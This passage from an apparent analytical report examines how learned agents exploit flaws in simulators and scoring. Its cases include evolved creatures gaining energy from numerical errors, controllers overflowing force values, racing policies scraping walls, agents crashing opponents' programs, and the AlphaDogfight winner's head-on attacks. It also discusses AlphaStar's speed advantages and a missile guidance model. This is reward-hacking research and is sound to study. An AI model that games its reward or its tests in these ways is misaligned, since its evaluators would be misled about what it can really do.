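The simulated part therefore gains energy at every step, and gains much more when it moves quickly. With a step of a hundredth of a second, a slow swing that takes about six seconds gains 1 per cent in a second, while a twitch of about five cycles a second (ω = 30) multiplies its energy roughly 5,500 times. Reducing the step to a thousandth of a second still leaves a factor of about 2.5 and takes ten times as much computing, so a better integration method is a more effective repair than a shorter step. These figures don't describe Sims's creatures directly, because the creatures had powered joints and moved through water, but they show how an engineer could check a simulator on normal motion, find an error of 1 per cent and miss a far larger error in fast motion. Sims patched the fault, and the creatures then evolved other ways of moving that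 obeyed the laws of physics.

In 1997, Feldt tried to evolve software for the gear that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the controller varies the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft smoothly. Feldt expected slow progress but got almost perfect controllers nearly at once, even for heavy bombers. The controllers were producing a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, as an old car's mileage counter does. The simulator then recorded no force, and hence no stress on the aircraft or its pilot, although the same controller would have pulled on a real aircraft with enormous force.

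*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes how Feldt diagnosed the problem but does not mention a fix. If the software had stopped with an error when a number overflowed, these controllers would have received no score. Feldt's experience led to theories about deliberately using evolution to find bugs in software.

A simulator can make a subtler mistake by leaving out an event that should happen. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined neural networks that had learned to predict the movement of a four-legged robot. The versions it rebuilt were accurate on recordings held back for testing, but the 10,000 rows of recorded data contained no falls. When policies trained in these simulators, the most common design predicted a fall in at most about one of 512 episodes (0.2 per cent). In physics, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes.

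The recorded data lacked failures, so the policies had no penalty to learn from, as with the monsters that never fired in the imitation of Doom, and they got stability without having to work for it. The audit also found that the situations and commands the policies met in the learned simulator were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the policy that the simulator's original developers had trained.

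### What happens when two bodies overlap

Collisions are hard to simulate because a simulator advances in steps. Between one step and the next, a moving object can end up partly inside another, and the software then has to push the two apart. This push is a correction, not a real force, but it still moves the objects, so an agent that can trigger it can gain energy from nothing.

When Sims rewarded his creatures for jumping, they found an error in the collision code. If a creature knocked the corners of two of its own body parts together in a certain way, the code threw it into the air, until Sims patched that error too.

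In later work on soft robots, the simulator saved computing time by estimating how unstable a creature was from its number of cells and taking longer time steps for small ones. Creatures evolved to consist of only a few cells. During the long steps, their lowest cells sank into the ground before the software detected the collision, and the correcting force pushed them up again. This made the creatures vibrate, which carried them quickly across the floor. The researchers increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum size and changed the calculation of the time step. A time-saving feature unrelated to contact had let the creatures' size affect how accurately they were simulated. Agents might find a similar exploit in a combat simulator that updates distant aircraft less often to save computing.

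Contact errors can also let agents get past obstacles. In NERO, a video game in which players trained robots by building walls around them, the robots learned to wiggle straight up the walls by exploiting a little-known bug in a commercial game engine. After the developers closed the loophole, the robots walked round the walls as intended.

Fixing one error in a simulator may not be enough. William Punch and a group of physicists used an evolutionary algorithm to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and it put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their model to forbid this. The algorithm then used another gap in the model to break another physical law, and the physicists abandoned the collaboration.

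Faults like these remain in widely used software. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks that score robot policies on tasks such as putting a can in a basket. In one episode, the robot had placed the can correctly, but the can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 metres a second in a single 4-millisecond step, and it flew out. The physics engine, PhysX, had registered a nonexistent overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall. The typical false overlap on this task was 21.5 millimetres, and removing it in one step takes a speed of 5.4 metres a second (0.0215 ÷ 0.004).

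Zhou and colleagues traced the false contacts to a single constant. PhysX uses triangles to measure the distance between objects, and it has a special rule for triangles below a minimum area, which it treats as invalid. The minimum works out at about 1.7 square centimetres, large enough for the rule to affect pieces of a thin basket wall. In a later version of PhysX with a far lower minimum, all 20 of the false contacts they had reproduced outside the simulator disappeared.

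The fault worked against the robots, so it was not an exploit. On the five tasks where it was most common, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained such an ejection. Nobody had trained the policies to seek it out. But an agent rewarded for making objects move fast would have had many chances to exploit it, and a test that scored only success or failure would have counted the effects of the engine's error for or against the agent.

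One way to repair a fault like this is to limit how fast the engine may push objects apart. With that limit on throughout new trials, the same policy's success on one basket task fell from 87.5 to 50 per cent, apparently because the limit interfered with something the task needed. Correcting the constant worked much better. The policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes, compared with 89 before, and no object flew out.

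Changing the engine would not have fully solved the problem either. Zhou and colleagues placed the can in 300 positions inside the basket, with no robot present. PhysX threw it out in 91 per cent of them and MuJoCo, which separates objects more gradually, in 5 per cent. When they made MuJoCo separate objects faster, the figure rose to 42 per cent. But separating objects gradually can also cause errors. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that soft contact can let a part slide into place in a simulated assembly where the real part would jam, and warns that reinforcement learning can favour policies that exploit numerical artifacts.

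### Racing cars that used the wall as a brake

*Gran Turismo Sport* is a commercial driving game with a reputation for realistic physics. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Fuchs, Song and colleagues (2020) rewarded a policy for its progress along the centre line of the track. The policy learned not to brake and, in sharp curves, to scrape the car along the wall so that the contact turned it.

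It is hard to tell whether the fault lay in the training objective, the simulator or both. Fuchs and colleagues blame the discounting of future rewards, which is part of the training objective. They argue that braking reduces progress immediately and helps only later, so a learner that gives too little weight to the future will not brake. A follow-up paper, *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), says that the wall penalty stops the policy from learning to save time by hitting the wall. If hitting the wall does save time in the game, the simulator is also at fault, because a collision that could end a real race only slows the car. Comparing the grinding policy's lap times with those of a policy that brakes would help to separate the two explanations.

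The repair was a penalty that grows with the square of the car's speed v, and so with its kinetic energy:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{progress}} - c_w \lVert v_t \rVert^2 \quad \text{while the car touches a wall}$$

The constant c_w sets how severe the penalty is. Fuchs and colleagues had also tried a fixed penalty, which penalizes a light scrape as much as a crash at full speed. Depending on the size of the fixed penalty, the agent either ignored it or braked to a standstill to avoid touching anything. With the speed-dependent penalty, the agent still drove fast. Its best lap on the first track took 75.913 seconds, against 76.062 for the fastest of more than 52,000 human players.

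GT Sophy, the agent that later beat champion players, was penalized for hitting walls, leaving the track and losing grip. Sony AI's *Training the World's Fastest Gran Turismo Racer* explains that without the penalty for leaving the track, an agent might learn to cut corners. When Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) removed that penalty in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, the average lap over five training runs became slower, and many more laps went outside the course.

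Penalties for contact with other cars were harder to set, because the game records that two cars have touched but not who was to blame. The team tried to work out blame from the circumstances of each collision, but race stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. For the final races, Wurman and colleagues penalised the agent for every collision it was involved in, whoever had caused it. The penalty supplied a consequence that the simulator left out, and the team needed human judges to tell them when it was high enough.

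### Winning by leaving the field

The StarCraft units that walked out of the controlled area exploited a gap between two pieces of software. The designers closed it by stopping the game's own combat program from taking over. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that these experiments used no reward shaping, the practice of giving extra rewards for intermediate steps such as damaging an enemy. Designers often suspect these extra rewards first when an agent misbehaves, and removing them is a sensible precaution against agents that collect them over and over. Leaving them out did not prevent this exploit, because the agents really were winning.

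*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* describes a 1997 student competition in five-in-a-row, played on a board of unlimited size. One entry, an evolved neural network, could choose squares at enormous distances, and it learned to open with such a move. The opposing programs enlarged their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory, crashed and forfeited the match.

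The error in that contest was in the opponents' code, and the board worked as its rules said. A learned opponent in a military test could likewise win by flying to coordinates that make the system under test fail. As with false reports fed to a command system, such a win would reveal a real weakness only if an enemy could cause the same failure outside the simulator.

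## Why did the AlphaDogfight winner attack head-on?

In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the simulated gun did damage whenever an aircraft's nose pointed closely enough at an enemy within range, whichever way the enemy was facing. Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, trained an agent that flew straight at its opponents and aimed more precisely than they did. It won the tournament and then beat a human F-16 pilot five fights to none. Pilots and engineers disagreed afterwards about whether the head-on attack was a good tactic or exploited a flaw in the simulated gun.

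### Eight teams and one simulator

The trials were preparation for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution, which aimed to increase pilots' trust in autonomous aircraft. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the events, which its staff describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). DARPA chose eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin. They competed in November 2019, in January 2020, in an extra round in May 2020, and finally over three days in August 2020.

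APL built its simulator around JSBSim, an open-source program that calculates how an aircraft flies. Agents flew a model F-16 that could move and rotate in all three dimensions, using its ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle. Pope and colleagues, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, consider JSBSim far more realistic than the simulators in most earlier research on machine-learned air combat. So although the simulated gun was very unrealistic, agents had to aim it by flying a fairly realistic aircraft.

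APL also wrote opponents for the teams to practise against. The simplest, Zombie, flew straight and level at a fixed speed, much like a cruise missile. Rosie changed height and speed slightly on a timer. BUD FSM detected the current situation in the fight and responded with a scripted action, such as braking hard to make a pursuer overshoot. AlphaMav0 learned by self-play. DeMay and colleagues trained their learned agents on gradually harder tasks, which can remove the need for reward shaping.

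On the last day of the finals, Heron's agent beat Aurora Flight Sciences' agent by 17 kills to 2 and Lockheed Martin's by 16 to 4. It also fought a human pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course. He wore a virtual-reality headset, and his display showed information about the enemy that a real cockpit would not, because APL wanted him to have roughly the same information as the agent. Heron's agent scored what DeMay and colleagues call quick kills against him at the merge, the moment when two approaching aircraft pass each other.

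### A gun without bullets

The simulator had no bullets, and no agent pulled a trigger. The weapons engagement zone was a cone extending forwards from the aircraft's nose, and an enemy inside it lost health at every moment. Pope and colleagues give its aperture as 2 degrees and its range as 500 to 3,000 feet. The rate of damage per second depended only on the distance d in feet:

$$D(d) = \frac{3000 - d}{2500} \quad \text{for } 500 \le d \le 3000$$

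The damage rate rose from zero when the aircraft were 3,000 feet apart to 0.4 at 2,000 feet and 1 at 500 feet. It was zero at any distance outside that range. An aircraft won when its opponent's health ran out or its opponent went below the minimum height of 1,000 feet. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw.

Aviation Today reported that Ben Bell, a senior engineer at Heron, described the target area as a "one degree cone". He and the Lockheed Martin team probably meant the same cone. Pope and colleagues rewarded their agent for aiming to within about 1 degree of the enemy's centre, which suggests that the cone extended 1 degree to either side of the nose and was 2 degrees across. Such a cone is about 105 feet wide at 3,000 feet but only 17 feet wide at 500 feet, roughly half an F-16's wingspan.

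Pope and colleagues don't give each aircraft's starting health. They report that some training fights ended one step after the first hit, although a step lasted a fiftieth of a second and the formula removes at most 0.02 units in that time. Either the starting health was very low, some of those aircraft had already lost most of it, or the simulator scaled the damage in a way the formula doesn't show. Accounts of the finals fit a higher starting health better, because some fights took several passes. The calculations below assume a starting health of 1 unit for illustration.

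The listed ways a fight could end do not include a collision, so the simulator probably let two aircraft fly through each other, or at least did not count a collision as a loss for either.

### One head-on pass

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other at 450 knots each. They close at 900 knots, or about 1,519 feet per second, so each crosses the other's zone in 2,500 ÷ 1,519 = 1.65 seconds. If one aircraft keeps the other in its cone throughout, the damage it does is the rate added up over that time. With v as the closing speed and x as the distance:

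$$\frac{1}{v}\int_{500}^{3000} \frac{3000 - x}{2500}\,dx = \frac{1250}{v} = \frac{1250}{1519} \approx 0.82$$

The damage mounts as the aircraft get closer.

| Distance between the aircraft | Time | Damage | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 2,000 feet | 0.66 s | 0.132 | 16% |
| 2,000 to 1,000 feet | 0.66 s | 0.395 | 48% |
| 1,000 to 500 feet | 0.33 s | 0.296 | 36% |

More than a third of the damage comes in the last third of a second, so an agent that turns away early to avoid a collision gives up much of its score. Slower passes do more damage because the target spends longer in the zone, and a perfect pass at a closing speed below about 740 knots does more than 1 unit of damage.

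An aircraft 1,500 feet behind its enemy does 0.6 units of damage a second. In 1.4 seconds it would do as much damage as the head-on pass, and it could keep shooting without taking any damage in return. But reaching this position against a capable opponent can take several turns, while an aircraft in a fight that starts on equal terms can get a head-on shot almost at once.

In a head-on pass, both aircraft are at the same distance, so each does damage at the same rate while its aim is good. An aircraft can gain an advantage only by holding the enemy in its cone for longer. In Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight*, Heron's engineer, Bell, says of the victory over Lockheed Martin that both agents had their noses on target and were doing damage, and that Heron won many of the fights when its opponent's nose drifted off by a degree.

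The gun turned small differences in aim into large differences in results. Suppose one aircraft is on target 95 per cent of the time and the other 85 per cent, with the lapses spread evenly. The better shot always wins, because its enemy's health runs out first. By then it has lost 85/95 of its own health, so it survives with about 11 per cent.

If each moment on target instead carried a small chance of a disabling hit, as with real shells, the better shot would get the first such hit in 95 ÷ (95 + 85), or 53 per cent, of the fights that end in one. With the simulated gun, the same edge in aim makes victory certain. A real cannon would fall somewhere between the two, since it may take several hits to bring down an aircraft, but the simulated gun is the extreme that most favours a slightly better aim.

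The scoring magnified the effect. Pope and colleagues write that Heron's agent usually had little health left after fighting theirs. The simulator still counted each of these fights as a full win, and the paper mentions no loss of thrust or control as health fell. A real aircraft that close to destruction might not get home.

### What the gun left out

The omissions that matter here are those that make attacking head-on look better than attacking from elsewhere.

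Leaving out the shells' flight time exaggerates hits from both the front and behind, but more from behind. If a shell leaves the gun at 3,400 feet per second and doesn't slow down, it takes about 0.6 seconds to reach an aircraft 3,000 feet away that is approaching at 450 knots. It takes about 0.9 seconds to reach an aircraft at the same distance that is flying away at the shooter's own speed.

In the simulator, the fight ended as soon as one aircraft's health reached zero, so the other aircraft survived. In a real head-on exchange, shells the losing pilot had already fired would still be in the air, and both aircraft might be destroyed. An attacker from behind does not face this risk.

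The simulated gun also had no dispersion, the scatter of shells around the point of aim. Real shells can miss even when the nose is on target, and they are more likely to miss a small target. A fighter is a much smaller target from the front than from above as it banks into a turn. The simulated gun did the same damage from either angle, which probably favoured the head-on attack.

The simulator's clearest bias was that it left out wreckage and did not penalize very close passes. In a real fight, an aircraft that keeps its aim until the enemy is 500 feet away has a third of a second left before impact. Even if it could instantly begin a turn at nine times the force of gravity, it would move only about 16 feet sideways in that time. Shooting the enemy down doesn't remove the danger, because the wreckage keeps coming.

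A human pilot flinches from a collision, but a computer flying a real aircraft would not. If the simulated enemy represents an uncrewed aircraft, not flinching is accurate, and the only fidelity artifact is that it survives when it should hit something. An enemy with many cheap uncrewed aircraft might even accept heavy losses to shoot down expensive crewed ones. Sandboxx News quotes Bell as saying that the agent would take a 51 per cent chance of a kill at a neutral merge. At those odds, an air force would lose almost as many aircraft as it destroyed, which could be sensible if it were losing drones but terrible if it were losing crewed F-16s.

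### How Heron's agent fought

The Center for Public Integrity's report on the finals said that Heron's agent immediately turned towards its enemy and flew straight at it with its gun on target. It veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Against other computer agents, it won 213 fights and lost 16, a win rate of 93 per cent in fights that ended in a kill. That is far above 51 per cent, as one would expect when the agent with the better aim wins nearly every exchange of gunfire.

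Air Force pilots are not allowed to practise this attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2020), in force at the time of the finals, set a minimum distance of 500 feet between aircraft in most daytime air-to-air training. The later edition (U.S. Air Force, 2022) also requires attackers to stop any gun attack inside 9,000 feet if they are more than 135 degrees from the target's tail, or roughly ahead of it. That distance is three times the range of the simulated gun, so a pilot who obeyed the rule would never fire such a gun head-on.

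An F/A-18 squadron commander who wrote about the trials for The War Zone says the Navy has a similar ban. He explains that most pilots don't have the habit of taking shots from the front because they can't train for them. These are peacetime safety rules, so a tactic that breaks them can still be sound in war. But the 500-foot limit also has a combat purpose. The Center for Public Integrity notes that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris and wreck his own engine.

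Banger's habits, which suited real flying, therefore put him at a disadvantage in the simulator. The War Zone counts 15 valid uses of the gun by the agent over the five fights and none by the pilot. After four defeats, Banger said that the standard things fighter pilots do were not working, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). He had noticed he was losing most of his health in the first turn and decided to stay out of the line of the agent's nose.

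In the fifth fight, the human pilot turned hard away from the agent and dived to about 13,000 feet, hoping to draw it towards the ground. For a while the agent couldn't point its nose at him, but then it got behind him and won. Both aircraft had spent a long time turning at nine times the force of gravity, but neither the agent nor the pilot, who was flying in a headset, had to bear the physical strain.

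That last fight is good evidence that Heron's agent could also manoeuvre for position against an expert who was trying to avoid its head-on attacks. The StarCraft agents that walked off the field, by contrast, had learned to do little else. The squadron commander was impressed by how efficiently Heron's agent managed its speed and height, which doesn't depend on the gun model.

Banger, the human pilot, also changed his defensive tactics to escape the simulated gun, a threat that may have existed only in the simulator. The hiders had responded in a similar way when they locked every box.

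### Why Lockheed Martin's agent broke off

The agent that finished second flew in the same simulator with the same gun, but it attacked less persistently from the front. Pope and colleagues built it from three low-level policies, each of which fought in a particular style, and a fourth policy, the selector, which chose between them ten times a second. They trained the three low-level policies separately and gave each its own reward.

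| Policy | Position the reward favoured | Reward for a gun hit | Resulting style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control zone | Behind the enemy and pointing at it | Much the same at most ranges | Works its way onto the enemy's tail |
| Conservative shooter | Pointing at the enemy from any side | Much the same at most ranges | Holds a firing position, even for low damage |
| Aggressive shooter | Pointing at the enemy from any side | Doubles between 2,900 and 1,000 feet | Takes close, damaging shots and risks a counter-attack |

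The control zone is the region behind an aircraft from which an attacker can respond to anything the defender does. Fighter pilots helped the team design the reward for the control zone policy. The two shooter policies were not rewarded for being behind the enemy, and they learned to attack from all sides, including head-on. Lockheed Martin's agent also beat a graduate of the Weapons Instructor Course by five fights to none, partly with head-on shots. Two teams with different training methods both arrived at head-on attacks, which suggests that something in their shared simulator made these attacks effective.

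In the final against Heron, Lockheed Martin's agent usually did not survive the first exchange of fire. It scored 7 per cent more hits than Heron's agent, but from further away, so each hit did less damage on average. Pope and colleagues noticed that Lockheed's agent seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet and start positioning itself for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking.

Under the damage formula, a perfect head-on pass does 23 per cent of its total damage between 800 and 500 feet. At a closing speed of 900 knots, an agent that stops at 800 feet does 0.64 units of damage instead of 0.82. It would lose to an equally accurate opponent that continued to 500 feet.

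Pope and colleagues suspect that the cause was their decision to multiply the aircraft's health by ten during training, which they did to give the shooter policies more practice inside the gun's zone. With so much health, no single pass could decide a fight, and a good position for the next pass mattered more. They also didn't include the opponent's remaining health in the agent's inputs, so the agent sometimes turned away from an opponent it had almost beaten.

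Their published reward formula points to a more direct cause. The reward for a gun hit included a factor that faded at close range:

$$f(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d - 1000)/50}}$$

This factor is 0.98 at 1,200 feet, 0.5 at 1,000 feet and 0.02 at 800 feet. Over the same distances, the simulator's damage rate rises from 0.72 to 0.88. The penalty for being in the enemy's sights stayed almost at full strength until about 500 feet. Inside 800 feet, Lockheed Martin's agent therefore had almost nothing to gain by shooting and a good deal to lose by being shot at. Its reward favored breaking off, even though that was the wrong choice under the contest's rules.

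The selector's reward included the same factor, so training gave it little incentive to correct the shooters. The formula and the extra health may both have contributed to the head-on attacks, but the paper reports no experiment that separates their effects.

In a real aircraft, turning away at 800 feet might well be wiser than continuing to 500 feet. Lockheed Martin's agent lost the final partly because its reward made it more cautious than the simulator required. Pope and colleagues argue that their agent would suit situations where survival comes first and nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible. As the runners-up, they had an interest in saying so, but their argument is consistent with what the simulator left out.

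### An artifact or a difficult shot?

Colonel Dan Javorsek, a former F-16 pilot who managed the programme for DARPA and co-authored the Lockheed Martin paper, had reservations about the result from the start. According to The Next Web, he told reporters that some of the agent's behaviour was certainly peculiar and that it might have been "latching onto some weird digital artifact" that gave it an advantage. He didn't say what the artifact might be. Fortune (2020) quotes him as saying that pilots never trust anything that rests on simulation alone.

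His employer, DARPA (2020), was less guarded and credited the win to "aggressive and precise maneuvers" that the human pilot couldn't match. But Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, told FedScoop that the test was "totally AI theater".

Other people with relevant experience thought the agent had found something real. Eric Squires led work on the entry from the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI), which finished sixth. The fighter pilots his team interviewed said that winning a dogfight meant getting behind the opponent and staying there. In an article by GTRI (2020), he presents Heron's head-on attack as a difficult manoeuvre that pilots rarely use, and as a sign of how much the agent had learned by itself. He also says a gap remains between the simulator and live flight.

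The squadron commander in The War Zone makes the best case for this view. He calls a head-on gunshot a low-probability shot, and his reasons mostly concern the pilot. A pilot has about three seconds to work out where the target is heading, how far away it is and how far ahead of it to aim, while avoiding a collision. A computer could do these calculations faster and wouldn't be distracted by danger. If the shot is poor mainly because people aim badly under pressure, then it is a good tactic for a machine that aims well, and the pilots' experience is no evidence against using it.

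This argument supports the agent's accurate shooting better than its head-on attacks. Its aim might carry over to a real aircraft, although Heron's agent always knew exactly where its enemy was, and the commander concedes that supplying such information in a real fight would be a considerable task. But a head-on attack also has to be worth the risk of exchanging fire. That depends on how real shells behave, whether the loser's last burst hits, and whether the winner can get past the wreckage. Better aim helps with the shells, does little about the last burst, and may make the wreckage harder to avoid, because the attacker has to fly so close to shoot.

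The two sides are therefore partly talking about different things. Javorsek doubts the margin of victory, and has good reason to, because the simulator exaggerated the effect of small differences in aim and ignored the main dangers of a close pass. Squires and the commander are talking about skill, and the fifth fight suggests that much of it was real. With a real gun, a head-on attack might still be a reasonable option for an accurate, expendable aircraft, but it would be very surprising if it won 93 per cent of the time.

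Neither Pope and colleagues nor DeMay and colleagues report rerunning the fights with random hits, collisions or a different damage formula, so their papers don't show how much of Heron's success depended on the gun. Lockheed Martin's use of tenfold health in training comes closest to such a trial. The agent trained that way gave less priority to the first exchange, as one would expect if the appeal of head-on attacks depended on how much damage a single pass could do. But the two teams' agents differed in too many other ways for this to settle the question. The later flights of DARPA's modified F-16, described in Freethink's *Watch the first AI vs. human dogfight using military jets*, don't settle it either, because safety ruled out testing such an attack with live shells.

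For anyone using Heron's agent as a simulated enemy, how an aircraft lost would matter more than the overall score. An aircraft that lost at the first merge might have lost only because of how the simulator modeled the gun. Its designers would have better reason to worry if it lost as Banger did in the fifth fight, after a long turning contest that ended with the agent behind it.

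## What do simplified sensors, missiles and reaction times give a learned opponent?

The AlphaDogfight simulator made fighting easier in other ways besides the gun. Each agent received its enemy's exact position and could adjust its controls 50 times a second. A learned opponent has a false advantage if it receives information that no sensor could report, if it acts faster or more precisely than the equipment it represents, or if the missiles and radars in the fight are simpler than real ones. A long public argument about a StarCraft program's information and speed produced a good record of measurements. The evidence on missiles and radars is weaker, and the exploits described below are risks inferred from how researchers built their simulators.

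### Knowing exactly where to aim

Pope and colleagues report that the AlphaDogfight simulator gave each agent the enemy's roll, pitch and yaw rates, as well as its position, velocity and attitude. An aircraft rolls before it turns, so an agent with this information can respond before the enemy starts to turn. A radar measures a target's distance and direction well but reveals little about how it is banking.

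Exact directions matter because the agent had to keep its nose within about 1 degree of the enemy. Suppose instead that its sensor had a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of σ degrees both horizontally and vertically, and that the agent pointed wherever the sensor indicated. The chance of having the enemy in the cone at any moment would be

$$P = 1 - e^{-1/(2\sigma^2)}$$

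With an error of half a degree, the enemy is in the cone 86 per cent of the time, and with an error of 1 degree only 39 per cent. In the earlier example of a head-on pass, an aircraft that was on target 85 per cent of the time lost every fight to one that was on target 95 per cent of the time. A real system could average several readings to reduce the error, but a turning target moves while it does so.

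The control rate matters most at close range. Suppose an enemy in the centre of the cone turns across the line of fire at nine times the force of gravity. If we ignore the time it needs to roll, it leaves the cone after 0.6 seconds at 3,000 feet and after 0.25 seconds at 500 feet. A person takes roughly a quarter of a second to react to something they see, and the agent can make 12 corrections in that time.

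A computer on a real uncrewed aircraft could also send 50 commands a second, but it could not respond to the turn until its sensors had detected it and its software had processed the data. If the opponent represents a human pilot, 50 commands a second is also too high a rate.

Acting more often may have made little difference to Lockheed Martin's agent, though the evidence is weak. Pope and colleagues replaced one of its policies, which acted ten times a second, with a version that acted 50 times a second. Across 300 fights against the same three opponents, the agent's wins minus losses rose from 52 to 56. But the new version also had an extra penalty for getting too close, and the agent's other policy already acted 50 times a second, so we can't tell how an agent whose policies all acted ten times a second would have done. The team planned to add imperfect and estimated information to the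 simulator as a step towards using real aircraft.

### AlphaStar's camera and bursts of speed

In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat two professional players of the war game StarCraft II, Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, 5–0 each. In its announcement that January, *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind gave reasons to think the matches had been fair. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute, against 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. Scientific American reported that critics still called the fight unfair.

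One objection was that AlphaStar could see more of the map in detail at once than a human player, who has to spend time and attention moving the camera. AlphaStar received a list of all the visible units on the map and their properties. It could not see units that the game hides from a player, so its advantage was in attention rather than secret knowledge. A simulated air defence commander who could study every radar track at once would have a similar advantage.

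DeepMind replied that AlphaStar shifted its attention about 30 times a minute, much like the professionals. It also trained a version that had to move a camera, and reported that this version was almost as strong on its internal leaderboard. Komincz beat it in the one game they played in public. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) gives three possible reasons: the camera was hard to manage, the new version had trained for only half as long, or Komincz had found a weakness that AlphaStar had always had. He suspects the first two, but a single game can't show which reasons are correct.

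The other objection was to AlphaStar's speed. Korzekwa examined the replays and found that average rates were misleading. In their second game, Komincz had a higher average than AlphaStar and a higher five-second peak, at 615 actions a minute against 495. But Komincz reached his peak early in the game by switching rapidly between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, when its commands mattered more.

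Korzekwa then examined 15 games between professionals. The players' five-second peaks in combat were mostly between 200 and 350 actions a minute, and he could not confidently identify any above 450 that consisted only of fighting. AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions a minute over five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and more than 500 on six. It made these moves without the wasted clicks that inflate human totals.

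DeepMind originally concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through its click rate, reactions or interface. Five days after the announcement, it added a note that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Korzekwa thinks this speed advantage was large enough to substantially influence the result, though he also thinks the question is harder than many critics supposed. His evidence on speed is better than DeepMind's because he looked at what the actions were for. Neither DeepMind nor Korzekwa could show how many games AlphaStar would have won at human combat speed, which would have required replaying the matches with its bursts capped.

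### How AlphaStar did under limits

DeepMind built a new version with tighter limits, described in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019). The agent had to move a camera and could take at most 22 actions, not counting duplicates, in any five seconds. It needed about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw. It also decided in advance when to look next, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be even slower to notice a surprise.

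The cap of 22 agent actions in five seconds is less strict than it sounds. According to DeepMind's October announcement, also titled *AlphaStar* (2019), one agent action can combine a selection, a command and a target, and may count as three actions on the game's own counter. The cap therefore allows 264 agent actions a minute, or up to 792 on that counter. In practice, AlphaStar's fastest moments were slower than those of its human opponents. When it played as the Terran faction, it exceeded 487 effective actions a minute only 0.1 per cent of the time, while the humans exceeded 671 equally rarely. These figures don't separate combat from routine tasks, so Korzekwa's objection to the earlier comparison applies here too.

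Under these limits, AlphaStar played anonymously on the game's public server and reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three factions. Its ratings placed it above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. This is strong evidence that most of its skill did not depend on seeing the whole map or on extreme bursts of speed. The result can't settle the argument about the December matches, because the new version had trained for 44 days instead of 14 and faced different opponents.

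Vinyals and colleagues also trained agents with different action limits in a simplified set-up with one map and one faction. The table gives the agents' Elo ratings. A player with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64 per cent of games.

| Action limit, compared with AlphaStar's | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

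Halving the limit made almost no difference, while removing it made the agents worse. Vinyals and colleagues did not expect this. They suggest that the faster agents spent their training refining control of individual units instead of learning varied strategies. If the same happens in combat simulators, an opponent with unrealistic reflexes could be a poor test, because it would win some fights unfairly and would have learned fewer tactics.

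The camera mattered more. Agents that had only learned to imitate human games beat the game's strongest built-in program 87 per cent of the time with the camera and 96 per cent without it. The final version of AlphaStar kept some smaller advantages. It could select any group of units anywhere on the map, and could aim more precisely than a human at places outside the camera's view. Vinyals and colleagues write that AlphaStar did not seem to exploit these abilities, because it had started by copying human play. Wünsch said its control was excellent but did not feel superhuman. He helped set the limits and is one of the paper's authors, so his opinion is informed but not independent.

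AlphaStar also used information that no player could have, but only in training. A second network, which estimated how well each game was going, received the opponent's observations. In a test against fixed opponents, agents trained this way won 82 per cent of their games, compared with 22 per cent for agents trained without the extra information. The policy never received that information, and DeepMind did not need the second network after training. A tester therefore needs to know what a learned opponent receives while it is fighting, which may be much less than its designers used to train it.

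### A missile that never loses its target

Air combat now often begins beyond visual range, with missiles fired at aircraft that the pilot can't see. Gorton and colleagues put the limit of eyesight at roughly 12 kilometres on a clear day. Fewer than half of the air-to-air scenarios in their survey went beyond that range. Of the 24 groups of studies in their overview, only three let the agent control its radar and three let it use countermeasures. They point out that a simulator can handle these functions implicitly, but the agent then has no chance to use them well or badly.

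Scukins, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *BVR Gym*, describe an open-source simulator for such fights, which they built at the Swedish aircraft maker Saab and the KTH university in Stockholm. Its F-16 uses the same flight software as the AlphaDogfight Trials, with an autopilot added, so that the agent chooses only a heading, a height and a throttle setting. Since the performance of real missiles is secret, the team based its missile on public estimates. It accelerates to about four times the speed of sound, climbs into thin air to extend its range, and then steers by a rule called proportional navigation:

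$$a = N\,V_c\,\dot{\lambda}$$

Here a is the missile's sideways acceleration, V_c is the speed at which it closes on the target, and λ̇ is the rate at which the direction to the target changes. N is a constant, usually between 3 and 5. If the direction stays the same while the distance shrinks, the two are on a collision course and the missile flies straight. If the target moves sideways, the direction changes and the missile turns to cancel the change.

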